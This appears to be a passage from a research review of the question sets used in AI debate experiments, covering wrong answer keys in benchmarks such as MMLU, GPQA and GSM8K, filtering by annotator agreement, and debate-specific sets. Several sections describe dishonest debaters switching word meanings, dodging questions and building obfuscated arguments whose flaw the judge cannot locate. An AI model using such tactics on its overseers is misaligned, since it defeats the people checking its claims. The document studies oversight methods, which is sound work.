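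An invented example of an ambiguous question is whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The answer in the key is no, but a debater could argue that a camera with a long lens can pick it out from low orbit. A judge who accepts this may have reasoned well. The best verdict would be that the answer depends on what "visible" means, but the judge can't give that verdict in a debate with two options.

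On PrOntoQA, by contrast, nearly all of the same judge's mistakes came from its own faulty logic. Both samples are small, but they suggest the same protocol can fail for different reasons on different questions. Better judges would fix most of the PrOntoQA failures, but fixing many of the TruthfulQA failures would require better questions.

### How do researchers find wrong keys?

Checking a large test by hand takes a lot of work. According to Stanford AI Lab, MMLU has over 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and each subject needs its own experts. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of part of the test. Annotators looked for each question's original source and labelled any errors by type. Some errors were copying mistakes, such as a key that gives C when the source gives B. Other questions lacked the context needed to answer them.

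A quicker method is to check only the questions that models get wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave each question to several leading models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. They removed only 2 of 270 questions from MMLU's high-school maths section. But in three reading-comprehension tests they found problems with up to 30% of the questions, largely because the questions were open-ended and the keys didn't list every acceptable answer. QuALITY avoids this problem because its questions are multiple-choice.

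These counts are minimums, because the researchers never inspected questions where every model agreed with a faulty answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical search for suspicious questions in two of the same benchmarks. An expert who reviewed the flagged questions found 16 invalid ones that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

Errors in GPQA are harder to count because few people can check the questions. When specialists answered questions written by others in their field, they agreed with the key 65% of the time. Specialists make mistakes too, so the other 35% of the keys aren't necessarily wrong. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist later explained what they had got wrong, and counting these as agreements raises the figure to about 74%. The GPQA Diamond subset should have a better key, because it includes only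 questions where both specialists gave the expected answer, or where one did and the other made a clear mistake. Kenton and colleagues used the full dataset for their debates.

Estimates of Diamond's error rate vary widely. LabIndex, a website about AI benchmarks, cites an analysis by Epoch AI that puts invalid questions at roughly 5–10%. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a self-published audit by an independent researcher who used models to search for flaws, gives a minimum of 26%. That would be about 51 questions, but GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, so it disagrees with the key on only about seven. If all 51 keys were wrong, the model would have to match more than 40 of them by memorising them or predicting the writers' mistakes. The audit also counts questions with missing parameters or copying errors, where the intended answer may still be clear, so 26% is probably far too high an estimate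 of wrong keys.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys by comparing the answers of strong and weak models. They ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and estimated an overall ability, θ, for each model. They then modelled the probability that a model matches the key on a given item as

*c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

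Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, and an arbitrarily strong one with probability *d*. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the curve with *d* = 0 fits better, models match the key less often as they get stronger, which suggests the key is wrong.

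This method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each answer key, and classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. A model's classifications are imperfect evidence, and Land and Bikel treat the flagged items as ones for humans to review.

They flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond (4%) but count all six as false alarms, because experts had written and checked the questions. Strong models may have chosen the same tempting wrong answer. But at least one of the six looks arguable. The question is which of four problems in genomics are "the most common" sources of errors that are difficult to spot. The answer key lists two, and the most popular alternative among the models adds a third.

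### How errors spread to new datasets

Wrong keys persist partly because researchers build new datasets from old ones. Land and Bikel trace one error to a calculus problem in SciBench, a collection of science problems. A hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 metres, and the solver has to calculate the length of the prey's curved path. The right answer is 209.1 metres. When MMLU-Pro's creators turned the problem into a question with ten options, they included 209.1, but the key listed 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench, a test of model judges, uses the same key and pairs a response that gives 198.7 with one that gives 202.7. In a debate between these answers, even a judge who could do the calculation would have no correct option to choose.

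Reducing a question from four options to two can have the same effect. Suppose the answer key is wrong, but one of the other three options is correct. If researchers keep the key's answer and choose one of the other three at random, they keep the correct answer only a third of the time.

In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key gives 150, and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K copied the error and didn't include 240 as an option. Kenton and colleagues' method for turning GSM8K into debates would mark a program wrong if it printed 240. If any program printed 150, the supposedly honest debater would have to defend it. Vendrow and colleagues estimate that 5% of GSM8K's questions are flawed.

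New options can also create a second right answer. In one MMLU-Pro question about the most common way a virus kills a cell, the ten options include both bursting the cell and triggering its self-destruction. Land and Bikel consider both defensible, so a debater assigned the one marked wrong would have a good case.

Automated checks can also produce wrong answer keys. RM-Bench, a test of models that rate responses, includes a JavaScript function that should return two counts but returns only one because of a quirk in the language. The unit tests missed the bug, so the dataset labels the function correct. If researchers used this function in a debate, a critic could point out the bug and the judge would lose points for agreeing.

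### Should researchers keep only the questions everyone agrees on?

A common remedy is to keep a question only if every careful annotator gives the answer in the key. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both did this with QuALITY. It helps, but every question that debaters later rated as arguable or wrong had passed this filter. For 59% of the questions in Michael et al., the filter relied on only three annotators.

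A hypothetical example shows how much the number of annotators matters. Suppose 20% of questions are arguable, and each careful annotator has a 70% chance of matching the answer key on these and a 98% chance on the rest. A filter that keeps a question only if all three annotators match the key keeps 34% of the arguable questions and 94% of the clear ones, so arguable questions make up 8% of what remains. If all five of five annotators must match the key, arguable questions make up 4%.

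Adding annotators helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. For the factual part of RewardBench 2, another test of models that rate responses, two model judges independently labelled each response accurate or inaccurate, and the creators kept only the cases where the judges agreed. Land and Bikel still flagged 10% of the items.

For debate research, the larger problem is that the filter removes questions whose answer most people miss along with questions that have no definite answer. Suppose a story settles a question, but only 40% of careful readers find the answer. Three readers would all find it only 6% of the time, so the filter would remove 94% of such questions. But a judge may need debate most on these questions, where one debater can point out what most readers overlook.

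GPQA's filter is less harmful because it requires agreement only among specialists. It can keep questions that most people miss, but it removes most of those that divide the specialists. Leaving out MMLU's business ethics questions made the verdicts easier to score, but it similarly removed disagreements that debate is meant to help with, in this case conflicts between values.

The best argument for filtering out disputed questions is that a poor result on them is nearly impossible to interpret. If judges match the key only 60% of the time, the problem could be the debates or the key. It makes sense to test a protocol on clear questions first, since one that fails there is unlikely to do better on disputed ones. But success on clear questions is much weaker evidence that debate would help where informed people disagree.

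Researchers could keep some disputed questions and score judges on the probabilities they report. Suppose careful readers split 70/30 on a question, and the researchers score the judge against the answer of a randomly chosen reader. Under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, without the charge for extra rounds, a judge who reports 70% for the more popular answer averages −0.88, and one who reports 99% averages −2.0. Both judges would be equally accurate, but the first gets a better score for recognising that the question is arguable.

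Researchers should check the answer keys before they see the judge's verdicts, whatever filter they use. If they look for bad keys only among the judge's apparent mistakes, every question they remove raises the measured accuracy, and the questions where the judge agreed with a bad key stay in.

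## Do question sets written for debate avoid these problems?

QuALITY, MMLU and GSM8K were not designed for debate, so questions chosen or written for it might work better, and several groups have tried them. These questions solve some of the problems described so far but usually introduce others. The earliest attempt also revealed a weakness in debate that the reading-comprehension experiments have not shown.

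### Physics puzzles

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates between people about puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and then melts into that same weight.) The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but they preferred physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to judges, and they thought debate would have to cope with such concepts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020).

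The experimenters wanted questions that they could follow themselves, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that debaters reliably got right. Each question also needed one clear answer, could not be settled at once by a single argument, and could not involve much formal mathematics. The debaters also had to know the answer because they understood the problem. A question about slinkies failed this requirement. Videos showed exactly how a slinky behaves, but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation, so an honest debater could only have pointed to the video.

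Other questions failed because they left something unspecified, which the team discovered when they tried to argue for the wrong answer and found the argument reasonable. Checking an answer key this way takes little effort, and it may catch errors that annotators miss when they only look for the right answer.

The team aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Early debates, in which people wrote freely, didn't work reliably even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or drew attention away from the weak parts of their case.

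Stricter rules made it harder for debaters to dodge questions but revealed a problem with ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water therefore spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step was challenged, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick. On QuALITY, debaters can often tie a disputed claim to particular words in the story, which makes this tactic harder to use.

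Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as the remedy. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later challenge, and shows the judge any contradiction. With human debaters, a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes two more remedies that would be useful in other experiments. The first was to accept only judges who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such judges can follow an argument but don't already know the subject. The second was to let debaters ask a "question-definer" what the wording of a puzzle meant, so that disputes about wording could be settled without taking up the debate. This person was supposed to know no more physics than the judge, and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

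### Errors that neither debater can find

The team then ran into a harder problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains an error, but neither debater knows where the error is. The honest debater knows only that some step must be wrong, because the conclusion is false.

Their simplest example is a number too large for either debater to factor. A standard test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these two claims about factors is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also factor the number.

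The dishonest debater can repeat this move. Suppose every claim splits into two smaller ones, and exactly one part of any false claim is false. After ten rounds, a false claim has become 1,024 smaller ones, of which only one is false. A judge who checks one of these at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with the large number would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could probably explain why the two arguments differ. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they had studied, and saw no way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments can be just as long, and when they wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, each part already contained about 30 claims. The debaters' probabilities for the smallest claims differed by at most about four percentage points,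 so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

Most later experiments were very unlikely to encounter obfuscated arguments, because a debater on QuALITY can search the whole story for a line that contradicts the opponent, and a critic can often refute a faulty program with one input. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a newer protocol that may avoid obfuscated arguments, provided that small changes in the probabilities used in the argument don't affect its result. Where this condition fails, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful. Testing the protocol properly would require questions with much longer arguments than those in most debate datasets.

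The physics puzzles meet the requirement that the judge should need an argument rather than a missing fact. However, the team had only a few questions it was particularly happy with, and it mainly looked for ways debate could fail instead of measuring judges' accuracy. The book and its answers are also in print, so current models may have seen them in training.

### Claims that people already have views on

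*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. The researchers took claims from Check-COVID, a fact-checking dataset in which experts had compared each claim with journal articles. GPT-4o screened the claims for six qualities, including whether the wrong answer was plausible, whether people's beliefs might affect their judgement, and whether the wording gave the answer away. The researchers then narrowed the set by hand to 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

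The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser. Judges said whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each protocol.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
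|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were ten points more accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. For mainstream judges the difference was 15 points, about half of it because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics it was less than five points and not statistically significant. Consultancy did badly because judges often agreed with the adviser even when it was wrong. In the published counts, they ended up agreeing with it in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong.

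The ten-point lead may be partly due to the choice of judges. The researchers ran the consultancies first and then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more experienced and probably more careful. The 6.9-point rise is better evidence because it compares the same judges before and after the debates.

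The two groups of judges were about equally accurate before the debates, at 64% and 62%, so their general views evidently had little effect on how often they were right about particular claims. Believing in vaccines, for example, doesn't help a judge work out whether men produce more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome strong prior beliefs than the division into mainstream and sceptical judges suggests.

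There was also an information gap, because the debaters could read and cite web pages that the judge didn't see. The researchers collected factual sources to support the truth and misinformation to support the false version. This gives both debaters something to cite, as a QuALITY story does, but an accurate quotation from an unreliable website can contain a false claim. The researchers also had GPT-4o expand the search engine's short extracts into longer passages. They say they took care to reflect the original pages, but that is a weaker safeguard than a program that checks quotations word for word.

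A second test, with only model judges, used 146 true and 37 false claims about climate change. A judge that called every claim true would score about 80%. Accuracy on such an uneven set is hard to interpret unless researchers report it separately for true and false claims.

These claims have an expert-checked answer key and cover a subject that people care about, but they lack evidence that a liar cannot fake. Some of the answers are also disputable. For example, it is hard to refute the claim that infected people without symptoms "may" carry as much virus as those with symptoms.

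### New statements about ten technologies

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of those found in living things. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, followed by ten narrower pairs, making 100 pairs in all. They took the true statements from reliable sources such as NASA and wrote false ones of similar length and detail.

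The false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has managed to build one that flies reliably. In one of the narrower pairs, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. Debaters had to keep to the general statement that matched their side throughout. In this debate, the one on the false side argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The requirement to keep to the general statement addresses concessions in which a debater rewords the wrong answer until both sides are saying the same thing.

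Each human judge also saw only one debate, so they could not learn from earlier ones. In the main comparison, 92 people judged a debate and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 people took part in a consultancy, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing, so judges who changed their answers at random would have improved too. But of the 23 judges who changed their answers after a debate, 19 switched to the correct one. Random changes would have produced 13 or 14 correct switches on average, and 19 or more only about 1% of the time, so the debates probably helped. The comparison with consultancy is weaker, because the final accuracies differ by nine points with a standard error of nearly eight.

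Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them with other people or with models. Across the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after reading a debate. This ten-point gain is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the main comparison.

The low starting accuracy partly reflects how the researchers balanced the sample, not just what people knew. Where too many participants held the right general belief, or too many held the wrong one, the researchers randomly removed some of the larger group's responses. The low accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the topics were obscure. They include the first images of a black hole and the discovery of planets around other stars, which many people have heard of.

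The ten pairs on each topic are also related. Someone who believes that nobody has confirmed a planet outside the solar system will tend to choose the false statement in every pair on that topic. Before the debates, people's narrower answers matched their general beliefs 67% of the time. A hundred pairs about ten topics therefore give less varied evidence than a hundred questions on separate subjects. If the false side of one topic has an unusually convincing story, it can affect ten questions at once.

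Carro and colleagues used this overlap to test whether learning carries over. After a debate on one pair, 89 people answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is close to the result for people questioned about the pair they had seen debated, but not significantly better than chance. This is weak evidence that debate changes people's wider beliefs.

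No domain experts checked the statements. One general statement treated as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". Whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ, and an informed judge may find the supposedly false version, that nobody has yet achieved this, more accurate.

Many of the pairs also fail the test that ruled out the slinky question. In one, the judge has to decide whether the consultancy McKinsey expects thousands of working quantum computers by 2030 or only the first one. Reasoning about quantum mechanics can't settle what McKinsey wrote. Each debater can claim to remember the report, and the judge has no way to check. A judge may find the true side more plausible because it agrees with other facts, but that is different from following an argument to the step where it fails.

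People don't know the answers to these statements beforehand, as required, and researchers can use them to measure both the beliefs that debate corrects and those it makes worse. But the statements have no answer key checked by experts, and no argument could settle many of them.

### When the judge is a model

Writing new statements did little to stop the model judges from answering correctly without help, because the facts were already public. Their unaided accuracy averaged 79.6%. Gemini 3 Flash started at 92.9%, which left little room for improvement, and reached 96.0% after debate.

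The changes mentioned earlier for two of these judges involved few verdicts. GPT-5.2 rose nearly six points by gaining 11 correct answers out of 198, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell about six points by losing 12 out of 190. The judges read each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped, so GPT-5.2's gain could come from as few as six debates. The statistical test treats the two readings as independent, which probably makes both changes look more certain than they are.

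Carro and colleagues instructed judges to hold either the true general belief or, to make them mistaken, the false one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate shifted accuracy in the direction of the assigned belief, from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, though neither change was statistically significant. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, debate raised accuracy with the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

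These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge to respond authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that keeps the false belief may have found the debate unconvincing or may be staying in character, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. It would be better to test a model that doesn't know a fact than one that has to pretend not to know it.

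### Questions without an answer key

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the earlier study by some of the same researchers, used no answer key. Its researchers collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models for their views on each question five times, and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. They then compared how often debaters won when arguing for their own view and when arguing against it.

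Models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to rate the argument against that model's view higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

The first result fits the hope that honesty has an advantage in debate, but it could have a simpler cause. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared many of the debaters' moral views, so the side they believed may have won partly because the judge believed it too. Some of the dilemmas also had a fairly obvious answer, which would favour the same side. By removing questions that models answered inconsistently, the researchers probably removed many of those where both answers were easiest to defend.

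Subjective questions come closer to the conflicts between values that debate may eventually have to handle, but they give up any measure of accuracy.

### Marked errors

*FindTheFlaws* contains long solutions in which experts have marked the errors, and it covers five fields, including medicine and mathematics. The marked errors would remove much of the problem with grading maths by the final answer alone, because researchers could check whether a critic identified the right step.

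The marking takes a lot of expert time, which limits how quickly such a dataset can grow or be replaced once models have trained on it. The marking also restricts the dataset to errors that an expert could find. The obfuscated arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano would be missing, because by definition nobody in the debate can locate the mistake in them.

### Changing the measure

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure, which compares a truthful agent's score with a lying one's, on 100 problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and some of the debaters had a calculator. A judge who fully believes every agent gets ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, because the lying agent scores as well as the truthful one.

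Debate did best of the protocols tested. Consultancy did worse than giving the judge no help, and showing the judge a single argument, without any conversation, did no better than no help. The paper suggests that talking to the adviser made this judge easier to manipulate.

The judge's prior knowledge still affects this measure. A judge who can solve a problem alone, and gives the right answer a probability of 95%, scores ln 0.95 − ln 0.05, or about 2.9. A debate that taught this judge nothing would get the same high score, so researchers still have to measure how well the judge does without help.

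GSM8K has an answer key that researchers can check, and wrong answers to its problems are easy to produce, but these grade-school problems leave debaters little to explain. A calculator is also a small advantage compared with the one a much more capable system would have over its supervisor. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference in this experiment, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest the problems may have been too simple to need them.
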